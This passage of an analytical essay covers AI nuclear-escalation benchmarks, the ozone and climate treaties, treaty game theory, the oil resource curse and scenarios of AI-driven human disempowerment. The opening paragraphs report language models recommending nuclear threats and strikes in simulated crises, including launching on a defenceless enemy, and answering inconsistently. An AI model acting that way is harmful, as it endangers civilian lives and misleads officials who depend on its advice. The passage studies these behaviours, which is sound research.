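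The largest study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), found much less nuclear use. It used 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and varied the country being advised and the wording. Eight models answered every version five times, giving about 380,000 responses. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of answers, though they threatened to use them in 8 to 22 per cent. Nuclear threats and strikes together made up 31 per cent of answers when the model was advising North Korea and 10 per cent when it was advising the United States.

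Part of the gap between 2 per cent and Payne's 95 per cent arises because risk accumulates over repeated decisions. Payne's games averaged about 31 decisions, counting both sides. If each decision carried a 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, 47 per cent of games would include nuclear use in at least one decision. Reaching 95 per cent would take a chance of about 9 per cent per decision, so the games seem to have made the models more aggressive, unless the models themselves differed.

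*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested whether nine language models would launch a nuclear strike on an enemy that had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate. Five of them launched in most runs, whatever the language. Claude Sonnet 4.6, when already winning comfortably, launched in 40 per cent of runs in English and none in Japanese. When it was given the English prompt and told to reason only in English, the rate rose to 93 per cent; when told to reason in Japanese about the same prompt, it launched in 37 per cent of runs. Each figure rests on only 30 runs, and the prompt presented the decision as a move in a game because some models refused to answer when asked directly. The experiment tested restraint towards a helpless enemy rather than deterrence.

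None of these studies shows what would happen if officials consulted a model during a real crisis. Jensen and colleagues offered fixed choices, with no option to send a private message or ask for more information, and had no human answers for comparison. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, worry that AI would magnify people's blind spots and bury them in information while events sped up. Inconsistent answers are another danger, because an official in a hurry might ask only once. In the escalation scenarios, a model gave the same answer all five times to only 43 per cent of prompts, and for 24 per cent it chose a nuclear option on some runs and a non-nuclear one on others.

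## Ozone-destroying chemicals and carbon dioxide

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) thinned the ozone layer, and carbon dioxide warms the climate. People released both as a side effect of prosperity, by keeping food cold, heating their homes and driving to work, so fewer refrigerators or less coal would have reduced the damage. Governments phased out nearly all CFCs within a generation. They have been negotiating about carbon dioxide for more than 30 years, but emissions are still about as high as they have ever been.

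### A gas that was safe in the kitchen

Early refrigerators ran on gases such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, and leaks sometimes killed people. In 1928 Thomas Midgley, a chemist working for General Motors, found that a chlorofluorocarbon (CFC) would do the same job without catching fire or poisoning people. Manufacturers later put CFCs into air conditioners, spray cans and foam.

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland asked where all this gas went. Nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks CFCs down, so they drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off chlorine atoms. Each chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from a molecule of ozone, hands it to a loose oxygen atom, and is then free to start again:

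Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

One chlorine atom can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules. Ozone absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and cataracts and damages crops.

CFC producers disputed the theory, which nobody had yet confirmed in the stratosphere. The United States and a few other countries banned most CFC spray cans in the late 1970s, but other uses kept growing. In May 1985, three scientists at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station had fallen by more than a third in about a decade. Molina and Rowland had expected the ozone layer to thin slowly. They did not foresee a hole over Antarctica, which formed because clouds in very cold air speed up the reactions that destroy ozone.

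In September 1987, 24 countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which committed industrial countries to halve their use of five CFCs by the end of the century. Research aircraft were still collecting the measurements that would link the Antarctic ozone hole to chlorine. In 1990 the members replaced the cut with a complete phase-out, and in 1992 they brought the date for rich countries forward to 1996.

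Countries have now phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026). In 2009, NASA scientists simulated a world without any controls on these substances, in which two-thirds of the ozone was gone by 2065.

Recovery is slow because CFCs last for decades. Ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, according to the 2022 scientific assessment cited in the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. American government scientists now expect the Antarctic hole to recover in the 2070s, as The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) reports. The full 2026 assessment is due at the end of the year, according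 to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

The 2026 ozone hole was the seventh largest since satellite monitoring began in 1979. The Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty, attributes this mainly to an unusually strong ring of cold winds around Antarctica. One bad year is weak evidence of a setback, but a loophole in the treaty that lets factories use ozone-depleting chemicals as raw materials for other products is more worrying. Negotiators assumed that only 0.5 per cent of these chemicals would leak and that this use would decline (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026). Instead it grew by 163 per cent between 2000 and 2024, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026), and the leaks, together with debris from spacecraft, could delay recovery by up to a decade.

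### Why the treaty held

A small number of companies made most of the world's CFCs, and one of them, DuPont, made about a quarter. Governments could monitor the output of a few dozen factories instead of hundreds of millions of refrigerators.

These companies also stood to profit from selling replacements. DuPont had looked for substitutes in the 1970s but stopped because CFCs were cheaper. In 1986 it said it could have some ready in about five years if regulation created a market. So substitutes made the treaty easier to accept, and the treaty gave companies a reason to develop them.

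Members had to stop trading CFCs with countries outside the treaty, and later stopped buying products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators, from those countries. A country that stayed out would lose suppliers and customers. The treaty took effect only after at least 11 countries, representing two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it, so the bloc was large from the beginning.

China and India had used very few CFCs but planned to put refrigerators in hundreds of millions of homes. At first they refused to join the treaty, even though it gave poorer countries ten extra years to comply. In 1990 the richer members added a fund to pay the extra cost of switching to other chemicals. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

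The negotiators also expected to be wrong about the details. Members meet every year and take advice from panels of scientists and engineers. If they cannot reach consensus, a two-thirds majority can tighten the schedule for a chemical already on the list, and the change binds all members without further ratification. Adding a chemical requires an amendment. Under the Kigali Amendment of 2016, countries are cutting their use of hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), substitutes that spare the ozone layer but trap a lot of heat. WMO expects this to avoid up to 0.5°C of warming by 2100.

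Verification has worked partly because banned chemicals can be measured in the atmosphere. In 2018 scientists found that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012. Data from monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan helped them trace much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government then cracked down, and emissions fell. The source would have been much harder to locate if there had been no stations nearby.

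At their meeting in November 2026, the members could not agree on arrangements for new stations in poorly covered regions or on measures against illegal trade. The Ozone Secretariat reports that they also discussed a persistent gap between countries' reported emissions of HFC-23, a very powerful greenhouse gas, and what scientists measure in the air. They agreed only to encourage voluntary data sharing and to ask for more analysis. They gave the fund $695 million for 2027–2029, nearly half of it left over from earlier years, down from a record $965 million for the previous three years. The treaty's technical panel had estimated that the fund would need $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026).

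### Kyoto, Paris and the emissions gap

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, the first climate treaty with binding limits, set timetables like Montreal's but had no comparable trade restrictions. Industrial countries agreed to cut their emissions to about 5 per cent below the 1990 level, on average, by 2008–2012. Developing countries, including China, had no limits. The US Senate had already voted 95–0 against any treaty of this kind, and the United States never ratified Kyoto. Canada missed its target by a wide margin and withdrew in 2011. A country that missed its target faced a stricter limit in the next period, but could avoid it by refusing to take part.

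Most countries that stayed in the Kyoto Protocol met their targets, helped by the collapse of Soviet-era industry and the 2008 recession. But global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels grew by about half between 1990 and 2012.

The Paris Agreement of 2015 replaced negotiated limits with pledges that each country writes for itself. Nearly every country joined. Members must submit a new pledge every five years, but no rule requires them to keep their pledges. The shared aim is to hold warming well below 2°C and to try to limit it to 1.5°C. The United States left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in 2026.

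Every year the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) compares the pledges with this aim. It estimates that the world emitted the equivalent of 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025, counting other greenhouse gases by how much they warm the planet. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports that this was almost the same as in 2024. UNEP now considers a substantial overshoot of 1.5°C unavoidable. In the best case it examined, warming peaks at 1.7–1.8°C and returns to 1.5°C by 2100.

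| | Change in emissions by 2030 | Change by 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Needed for the smallest overshoot | −18% | −45% |
| If countries keep their pledges | −5% to −8% | −11% to −15% |

Both rows are relative to 2025. UNEP's summary, reposted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), puts the 2035 emissions gap at 16 billion tonnes, or 6 billion if the aim is only to stay below 2°C.

Countries are also falling short of their own pledges. Current policies would lead to about 2.8°C of warming by 2100. Meeting the pledges would limit it to 2.6°C, and also meeting every net-zero promise would limit it to about 2.1°C. The calculated gap between policies and pledges narrowed in 2026, mostly because UNEP had removed the American pledge, according to Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026). The Straits Times' *World falling ‘dangerously short’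 on climate action, UN chief warns* (2026) reports that American emissions rose by 133 million tonnes in 2025, far more than any other country's. The Paris Agreement doesn't penalise countries for withdrawing or for increasing their emissions.

The annual climate conference in Antalya in November 2026 ended without its main agreement. Business Standard reports that developing countries including India, China and Saudi Arabia, together with Russia, refused to let the text mention fossil fuels (*Energy security trumps climate action at COP31*, 2026). The European Union, Britain and several vulnerable countries then rejected a text without a clear reference to fossil fuels, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026). Money for poorer countries was the other big dispute. Members of the climate treaties never agreed on voting rules, so a few objectors can block a decision that members of the Montreal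 Protocol could settle by a two-thirds vote.

Fear of scarcity also made agreement harder in Antalya. Wars in Ukraine and the Middle East had made governments afraid of expensive fuel, and many of them cared more about that than about warming, a danger that comes from abundance.

### What became cheap

Technology did much better than diplomacy. In 2008 experts thought solar panels might become 25 to 40 per cent cheaper by the 2020s. The panels are now more than 90 per cent cheaper, and wind turbines cost 40 per cent less in real terms, according to a Financial Times column that The Irish Times reprinted in 2026. Lithium-ion batteries have become roughly 90 per cent cheaper since 2010. Since the Paris Agreement, solar capacity has grown seven times faster than forecasters expected, according to Scripps News' *UN report calls out US emissions* (2026). In 2025 renewable sources produced more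 of the world's electricity than coal for the first time.

UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), the draft agreement that failed in Antalya, credits the Paris Agreement with reducing expected warming. It compares the rise of more than 4°C that "some projections" showed before Paris with the 2.6°C that countries' plans now imply. This overstates the effect of the Paris Agreement, because it compares a pessimistic forecast with promises that governments are not keeping and attributes the whole difference to the agreement.

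The growth rate of emissions is more informative. Emissions rose by an average of 1.7 per cent a year from 1990 to 2015 and by 0.8 per cent a year since 2016. If the faster rate had continued, emissions in 2025 would have been about 9 per cent, or roughly 5 billion tonnes, higher. According to Yeniçağ's *BM 2026 İklim Raporu* (2026), UNEP estimates that solar and wind power avoided 4.1 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025. Some of that came from turbines and panels built before the Paris Agreement, so the two figures don't match exactly. China's building boom also slowed, but cheap clean power could plausibly account for a large part of the slower growth in emissions.

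Solar power became cheap partly because of politics. The cost of solar panels has fallen by roughly 20 per cent each time the total number ever made has doubled, and ten doublings at that rate cut it by 89 per cent. This required buyers for the early, expensive panels. Japan subsidised them in the 1990s, Germany guaranteed high prices for solar power from 2000, and China supported enormous factories. Kyoto gave European governments another reason to pay, and its carbon credits helped to finance some Chinese wind farms. But these were mostly national decisions, made for jobs, exports and energy security as well as the climate. I would give technology and national policy most of the credit and the treaties a modest share, though we cannot observe what would have happened without the Paris Agreement.

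Cheap solar panels have not been enough, because they add to the energy supply without closing any coal plants. Aviation and farming have no equally cheap alternative. The Irish Times column reports an estimate by Adair Turner, who chairs Britain's Energy Transitions Commission, that keeping warming close to 1.5°C would take extra investment of 1 to 2 per cent of world GDP, while 3°C of warming might cost 10 to 25 per cent. Even 25 per cent is well short of Bostrom's threshold for devastation, a loss of more than half of world GDP for over a decade, although much worse outcomes are possible.

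### Why few countries join a demanding treaty

The economist Scott Barrett's theory of treaties explains much of this history. No world government can force a state to join a treaty or stay in it, so a treaty lasts only if it is self-enforcing. This means that no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining, given how the others would respond.

In the example of the ten islanders, whoever clears a load loses 3 and everyone gains 1. Suppose that members of a pact clear their loads whenever this benefits the members as a group. If one member leaves a pact of four, the remaining three would only break even, so they stop clearing. The deserter then gets nothing instead of 1, so nobody wants to leave. A pact of five gives each member 2, but a deserter gets 4 without working because the other four carry on, so the pact shrinks to four.

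Changing the cost of clearing changes the size of the stable pact:

| Cost of clearing a load | Stable membership | Total gain if all ten clear | Total gain under the pact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2 | 85 | 17 |
| 3 | 4 | 70 | 28 |
| 8.5 | 9 | 15 | 13.5 |

Nearly all the islanders join only when there is little to gain from cooperating. When there is much to gain, most stay out and let a few others do the work. Real treaties can also attract members by asking for very little, roughly as the Paris Agreement did.

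Trade restrictions can change this result. Suppose each member refuses to trade with idlers, which lowers an idler's payoff by 0.5 per member and leaves the members' payoffs unchanged. With *k* other people in the pact, an idler gets *k* − 0.5*k* and a joiner gets *k* − 2, so joining is better when *k* is more than 4. Once five people have joined, the other five want to follow, and then nobody wants to leave. With three or fewer, the pact collapses. The Montreal Protocol therefore benefited from taking effect only after a large group had ratified it.

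Barrett also points out that the ozone problem was unusually easy to solve. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that controlling CFCs would cost the country about $21 billion and bring benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. Even if the United States had acted alone, it would have gained about $1.4 trillion, so it had reason to control CFCs without a treaty. The treaty was still needed to bring in countries with less to gain and to stop factories from moving to them.

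Carbon dioxide is much harder to control through trade restrictions than ozone-destroying chemicals are. Nearly every traded product involves burning some fuel, so a ban on trade with countries that emit too much would badly hurt the countries imposing it. The European Union taxes some imports for the carbon emitted in making them, a more limited measure that developing countries resent.

### Playing for a catastrophe

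Fear of a disaster might still bring states together where ordinary incentives fail. Manfred Milinski and colleagues tested this in 2008 with 180 students in Germany, who played in groups of six. Each student started with €40 and could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common pot in each of ten rounds. If the pot reached €120, everyone kept what they had left; otherwise, the group risked losing all its remaining money.

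| Risk of losing everything | Groups that reached €120 | Left after paying a fair share | Expected amount if nobody pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 of 10 | €20 | €4 |
| 50% | 1 of 10 | €20 | €20 |
| 10% | 0 of 10 | €20 | €36 |

The groups facing a 10 per cent risk were right not to pay if they wanted as much money as possible. At 90 per cent, success was worth five times as much as doing nothing, yet half the groups still failed. The failing groups collected about €113 on average, so most of their members gave a lot and lost it anyway. With only ten groups for each level of risk, the difference between five successes and one could be due to chance.

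Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg (2012) then tested what happens when nobody knows where the danger begins. In groups of ten, each student had ten chips worth 10 cents each, ten worth €1 each, and €20 that they could not contribute. Every chip contributed to the pot gave each player 5 cents, but if the pot was too small, each player lost €15. Players could make non-binding proposals and pledges before contributing.

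When players knew that the group needed exactly 150 chips, about eight in ten groups avoided the loss. When they knew only that the number was between 100 and 200, hardly any group contributed enough to have even a small chance of avoiding the loss. Uncertainty about the size of the loss made little difference.

The arithmetic explains why. If the others have contributed exactly enough for a player's share to bring the total to the threshold of 150, holding back one expensive chip saves €1 and costs €15. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, holding back a chip within that range still saves €1, but it raises the chance of disaster by one percentage point, an expected loss of 15 cents. The player also forgoes the 5 cents that each chip pays, for a total loss of 20 cents. The ten players together lose €2. This is the islanders' problem again, because the €1 saved is more than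 the player's own loss but less than the group's.

Better science would help only if it located the threshold very precisely. With these stakes, contributing an expensive chip pays for itself only if the range of possible thresholds is narrower than about 16 chips. In a 2014 follow-up with narrower ranges, Barrett and Dannenberg found that cooperation was strong when uncertainty was small and collapsed when it was large. Climate scientists cannot predict nearly that precisely when an ice sheet will become unstable, and the 1.5°C limit is a target that governments chose, not a known threshold.

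Students in a laboratory are poor stand-ins for states. They are strangers playing for small sums, whereas governments deal with each other for decades, can reward or punish one another through trade, and answer to voters and industries at home. States also differ greatly in wealth. Alessandro Tavoni, Dannenberg and two colleagues (2011) ran a game like Milinski's in which five in ten groups succeeded when players had equal wealth, but only two in ten did when some players had less money than others. When players could announce pledges, seven in ten groups succeeded with equal wealth and six in ten with unequal wealth. Announcing pledges seems to help, but each of these results also comes from just ten groups.

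Delay is probably the biggest difference between the ordinary game and climate change. Jennifer Jacquet and colleagues (2013) varied when successful groups received their reward. Seven of ten groups succeeded when players got the money the next day, and four of eleven when they had to wait seven weeks. When the money went towards planting trees that would benefit later generations, none of eleven groups succeeded. Much of the benefit of cutting emissions today will go to people who are not yet born, so in this respect the ordinary game makes cooperation look easier than it is.

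The success rates therefore can't predict how many treaties will work. The comparisons between versions of a game are more useful, since the players differ only by chance and the researchers change one thing at a time. These comparisons support Barrett's claim that people often fail to prevent a danger when each can save a little by contributing less, even if they agree about the danger and would all gain by preventing it. They are weaker evidence about how governments would behave once a treaty changes those incentives, because none of these games included anything like a trade ban.

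### Montreal as a template

People often treat the Montreal Protocol as a model for dealing with other dangers. *Ozone layer recovers, limiting global warming by 0.5 Celsius* (Braun, 2023) quotes the head of the WMO as saying, "Ozone action sets a precedent for climate action." The Kigali Amendment gives this some support, since it used the same institutions to address a climate problem, and members are phasing down HFCs. But it dealt with the same industry, and often the same companies, as the original protocol, and HFCs, like the chemicals before them, had substitutes. Fossil fuels, by contrast, supply about four-fifths of the world's energy, and whole countries depend on selling them.

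Governments can sometimes create the conditions that made Montreal easy. Subsidies made solar power cheap enough for countries to choose it out of self-interest, roughly as the prospect of regulation did for harmless refrigerants. The treaty is a good guide for other technologies to the extent that there are few producers, customers can get what they want in a safer way, and members can shut outsiders out of a valuable market. Screening DNA orders fits fairly well, because customers receive the same DNA and foreign suppliers could be led to screen by the need for access to American buyers, although there are hundreds of suppliers. Nuclear weapons fit badly, because a state that relies on them for its security has no harmless substitute.

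The Montreal Protocol could also succeed despite some cheating. Factories in China released thousands of tonnes of a banned gas for years, and the main effect was to delay the ozone layer's recovery slightly. But ten hidden warheads, or a contagious virus made from one order of DNA, could do their damage before any inspector noticed.

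## Oil wealth, automated economies and political accountability

People who emit carbon dioxide have some reason to emit less, because it eventually harms them too. The treasure islander with the fruit machine has no self-interested reason to share, because the others have nothing to bargain with. Nobody has built such a machine, but selling oil has put some governments in a fairly similar position.

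### Revenue without taxpayers

In economics, a rent is income far above the cost of producing what is sold. A rentier state lives largely on rents from abroad. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, Michael Ross (2001) collects explanations from specialists on the Middle East and elsewhere of how such income protects a ruler.

A government with enough oil money can tax people lightly or not at all, and people who pay little tax may be less inclined to ask how the government spends its money. The government can also buy loyalty with jobs, subsidies and favours. It can crowd out or ban the unions, merchants' associations and clubs that might organise against it, and pay for more soldiers and police. The oil industry also employs few people, so a country can grow rich without the educated, specialised workforce that has bargained with rulers elsewhere.

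A simple calculation shows how these effects fit together. Suppose that free elections would cost a ruler 20, and that if he refuses them, people withhold a fraction *s* of the taxes *T* they normally pay. He does better to allow elections when

*sT* > 20

Suppose a ruler who refuses the public's demands loses a share *s* of his tax revenue. If *s* is 0.5 and he raises 80 in taxes, refusing costs him 40, so he gives in. If oil brings in most of his money and he raises only 20 in taxes, refusing costs him 10, so he refuses. Handouts, police and bans on unions all lower *s*. If they reduce it to 0.2, even a ruler who raises 80 in taxes loses only 16 by refusing.

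Not everyone accepts the link between taxation and representation. Ross quotes the political scientist John Waterbury, who found that heavy taxes in the Middle East had caused revolts but little pressure for democracy. Rulers with oil wealth also need the cooperation of some of their people. The shah of Iran had plenty of oil money and a large army, but in late 1978 oil workers went on strike and exports nearly stopped. Many of his soldiers deserted, and he fled in January 1979.

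### Two centuries of data

Ross tested the theory on 113 states between 1971 and 1997. He scored each state from 0 (least democratic) to 10 and asked whether its oil exports, as a share of GDP, predicted its score five years later. He allowed for income, religion, membership of the OECD (a club of mostly rich countries) and the state's earlier score. Oil exports of about 45 per cent of GDP, the level in Nigeria and Kuwait in the 1990s, lowered the score by about 1.5 points. Exports of food and other crops had no such effect.

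The effect seemed largest in poor countries. In Ross's model, a new oil field that exports $10 billion a year lowers the democracy score of a country of 20 million people by 0.93 points if income per person is $800, but by only 0.16 points if it is $8,000.

The evidence for the mechanism was weaker. Oil's estimated effect shrank by 17 per cent when Ross added taxation to the model, by 7 per cent when he added government spending, and by 6 per cent when he added military spending, so most of the effect remained unexplained. More seriously, oil's effect was no longer statistically significant when he compared each country only with itself over time, as the studies of climate and conflict do.

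Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo addressed that weakness in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) by comparing each country with itself over time, using data from 1800 to 2006. They found no sign that oil made countries less democratic. They also examined 53 states that relied on oil or minerals. As resource income grew, only eight seemed to become less democratic, while 19 became more democratic and 26 showed no clear pattern.

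Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and replied that countries produced hardly any oil for most of those two centuries. Before 1918 no country produced $100 of oil per person a year, in 2007 prices. Four did in 1949, and 49 did in 2006. Until the 1970s, a few Western companies kept much of the profit. Governments then seized the oil fields or forced better terms, and by one estimate their share of the profits rose from 50 per cent in the early 1960s to 98 per cent by 1974.

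Andersen and Ross therefore let the effect of oil change at a chosen year, such as 1980:

effect of oil = *β* + *δ* × *D*

Here *D* is 0 up to 1980 and 1 afterwards. Haber and Menaldo had in effect assumed that *δ* was zero. Andersen and Ross found that it was negative, and that the total effect after the break, *β* + *δ*, was significantly negative for any break from 1982 to 1990. Simple counts show the same pattern. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without much oil became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without much oil did so at more than twice the rate of oil countries, and at five times the rate if oil countries are limited to those producing at least $500 per person.

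They also found a flaw in the study of the 53 states. Many of these states became more democratic, but countries without oil changed more over the same years. To judge oil's effect, one has to ask how the oil states would have fared without it.

The reply is more convincing about when oil began to matter than about how much it matters. In one version of the model, an extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowers a country's democracy score over five years by 1 point out of 100 if oil's effect is assumed to change in 1980, and by 4.7 points if it is assumed to change in 1984. Andersen and Ross concede that they cannot prove that nationalisation caused this change.

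If oil money props up rulers, losing it should weaken them. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) follows 36 countries whose output peaked and then fell for at least ten years. Ten years after the peak, 33 of them were more democratic. Many countries without oil also became more democratic in these decades, so a better measure is the change relative to the general trend. By that measure, the 36 countries gained about 9 percentage points after 15 years. Government revenue fell and protests increased, as the theory predicts. Other upheavals might have coincided with the peaks, but Andersen and colleagues think this is unlikely.

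Researchers disagree about whether oil weakens democracy. O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent, in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, used several measures of democracy and found no robust long-run effect. Brooks and Kurtz, in *Oil “Rents” and Political Development*, suggest that the field may be further from agreement than it was a decade earlier. But Ross (2015), in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, cites a pooled analysis of 246 estimates from 29 studies, which found that oil reduces democracy.

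Much of the disagreement is about countries that were already democratic. Ross reports mixed results for them, and some studies find that oil makes democracies more stable. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, point out that oil arguably paid for decades of democracy in Venezuela, and that Indonesia and Mexico became democracies despite being large producers. The best-supported claim is that, since about 1980, oil money in the hands of governments has helped autocrats stay in power. There is much less evidence that it turns democracies into autocracies.

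### Norway and Alaska

Norway was a full democracy long before it discovered its first big oil field in 1969. VoxEU's *Norway's wealth not just oil* gives this as the clearest difference between Norway and countries such as Libya and Nigeria. The government takes 78 per cent of oil companies' profits and puts its petroleum income into a fund it set up in 1990. Parliament makes the finance ministry responsible for the fund and the central bank runs it, according to the Norwegian government's *Government Pension Fund Global (GPFG)*. Over time, the government may spend only the fund's expected real return, which it now estimates at about 3 per cent a year.

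Norway's sovereign wealth fund is worth about $2.3 trillion and owns around 1.5 per cent of the world's listed companies, according to Hindustan Times' *World's largest sovereign wealth fund loses $30 billion in Q3* (2026). That is about $410,000 per Norwegian. Norwegians still pay income tax and a 25 per cent sales tax, so the government depends on them for much of its revenue.

Alaska's voters created the Permanent Fund in 1976, and since 1982 the state has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend from it. Alaska abolished its income tax in 1980 and has no state sales tax. The fund now supplies most of the state's general-purpose money, according to KTOO's *Alaska Senate leaders still aiming for $1,000 dividend despite high oil prices* (2026). Alaskans still argue every year about what their government does with the money, although by the logic of the rentier state they should have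 lost interest.

The dividend has proved less secure than it looked. A formula in state law used to set it, but in 2017 Alaska's supreme court ruled that lawmakers could pay less. The 2025 payment of $1,000 was the smallest ever after adjusting for inflation (KTOO, *Hey Alaskans, it's time to file for your PFD*, 2026). For 2026 the governor proposed about $3,600. The state House settled on about $1,500, which would have taken about 15 per cent of general-purpose funds (KTOO, *Alaska House passes budget with $1,500 Permanent Fund dividend*, 2026). One senator, defending a lower figure, asked whether people wanted schools for their children or large cheques. In the end, residents received $1,000 and a $200 energy payment (El Cronista, *Alaska sends $1,200 payments in October*, 2026).

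Evidence from Norway and Alaska suggests that oil does little harm where voters, courts and parliaments can already restrain a government. Bergougui and Murshed (2020) reached a compatible result for 100 developing countries, where the resource curse appeared when they did not account for earlier democratic institutions. But Alaska is also bound by the courts and constitution of a larger democracy. Both places were also already rich when the oil money came, so these two cases cannot separate the effect of good institutions from the effect of wealth.

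### Grain and Goliaths

Stored grain, a much older form of wealth than oil, may have shaped the first political institutions. Luke Kemp, who studies societal collapse at the University of Cambridge, argues in *Goliath's Curse* (2025) that large-scale domination began with wealth that was easy to seize. Hunter-gatherers had little worth stealing and could walk away from a bully, whereas farmers stored grain that a warlord could see, count and carry off. Where a few people also controlled the best weapons and the others could not easily leave, rulers emerged who lived off everyone else, in states that Kemp calls Goliaths.

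Kemp argues that inequality also made these states fragile. Elites fought over the spoils and took more from their subjects, who had less and less reason to defend the state when drought or invasion came. Many people may have been better off after the state fell. According to Penguin's summary, *Goliath's Curse* (2025) draws on a database of more than 440 societal lifespans over 5,000 years.

Reviewers admire the scope of Kemp's *Goliath's Curse* but have doubts about its evidence. Braham Dabscheck's review calls it a monumental work of scholarship, while the Irish Times review (2025) calls it powerful but uneven. The Peace Magazine review (2026) describes it as an all-encompassing grand narrative and notes that, as Kemp acknowledges, 99.99 per cent of the people who lived in the millennia it covers are missing from the historical record. It is therefore hard to know how ordinary people lived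 before or after a collapse. It is also hard to show that inequality brought down the states Kemp describes, because historians know of few large, equal states to compare them with.

Kemp's argument seems to conflict with research on oil, including Ross's, which suggests that seizable wealth has made autocrats more secure. But Kemp writes about centuries and Ross about decades. The rulers may also differ in whom they need. A king whose wealth came from grain depended on the peasants who grew it, and they could flee or rebel, while a ruler whose wealth comes from oil depends on far fewer people.

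### From oil to artificial intelligence

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, argue that AI could remove most of the dependence that remains. They are concerned with artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do nearly all the work people do. Their argument has four steps:

1. Companies replace workers with AI, starting with junior staff and moving up.
2. Wages lose their importance, and most income goes to whoever owns the AI, the chips and the power stations.
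3. Governments come to live on revenue from AI instead of taxes on wages.
4. Neither companies nor governments then profit from educated, healthy or contented people, so they invest less in them, and people have little left to bargain with.

In an earlier version of *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago compares AI to coal and oil because only very wealthy organisations can develop it and a few of them will control it.

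*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that the owners might lose control as well, even if no AI rebels and no single breakthrough occurs. It notes that economies, governments and cultures have served human interests partly because they needed human workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. Competition pushes organisations to hand more work and decisions to AI, since those that refuse fall behind. As people become less necessary, the pressure on these systems to serve them weakens. These losses of influence also reinforce each other, because AI-run companies can lobby for laws that favour them, and AI-made media can shape what voters want.

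Pensioners complicate both arguments. Most do no paid work, yet they receive a large share of public spending in rich democracies because they vote. Drago and Laine could reply that pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old themselves, in states that depend on those workers. Nobody has observed a democracy in which almost everyone was economically unnecessary.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these scenarios, raises the further objection that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. If AI stalls before it can replace most workers, the later steps do not follow.

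Current figures fit the first two steps only loosely. Pay and benefits made up 49.6 per cent of American national income before depreciation in the third quarter of 2026, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). The share is on course to fall below half for a full year for the first time since records began in 1929. But it has been drifting down since about 2000, and economists also blame foreign competition, weaker unions and the growing power of big companies.

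HRD America reports that American unemployment was only 4.0 per cent in November 2026, although employers cut 6,000 jobs that month. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. Canada's national statistics office, however, found that hiring of young people had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI. These figures do not show whether AI is making workers unnecessary. Even if they did, they would not show that people had lost political influence as a result.

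### How AI differs from oil

In most countries the state owns the oil in the ground, but private companies own the leading AI models. This difference matters if Andersen and Ross are right that oil began to protect autocrats only once governments captured the profits. AI profits might strengthen a few companies more than they strengthen rulers. Profits may also be smaller than Drago and Laine expect. If many companies sell models that are about equally good, competition will push prices towards the cost of running them, and most of the benefit will go to customers. Workers could still lose their wages in that case, but nobody would earn an income comparable to Saudi Arabia's oil income by replacing them.

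AI profits are also harder to tax than oil profits, because a software company can fairly easily shift its reported profits to another country, such as Ireland, whereas an oil field can't be moved. Data centres are harder to move than profits, so a government could tax them or the electricity they use. Countries without large AI companies would be worst off, because they could lose income tax from their own workers while the profits went abroad.

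Automation could also give governments less time to act than oil did. Norway had 21 years between its first big discovery and the law creating its fund, and it made the first deposit only in 1996. AI companies release better models every few months. The owners might become too powerful to tax before a parliament finished debating the tax. But replacing people takes longer than releasing a model, because firms have to reorganise around the technology.

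Companies' need for customers gives ordinary people real power over AI companies for now, but it may not last. Unlike oil exporters, which sell mostly to foreigners, AI companies sell to the same public whose jobs they may replace, so a boycott or a collapse in wages would hurt them. Some economists and business people find this reassuring. But if wages fell from half of national income to a tenth, owners could keep total spending the same by spending the difference on data centres, mansions and private armies, and companies would then serve those buyers.

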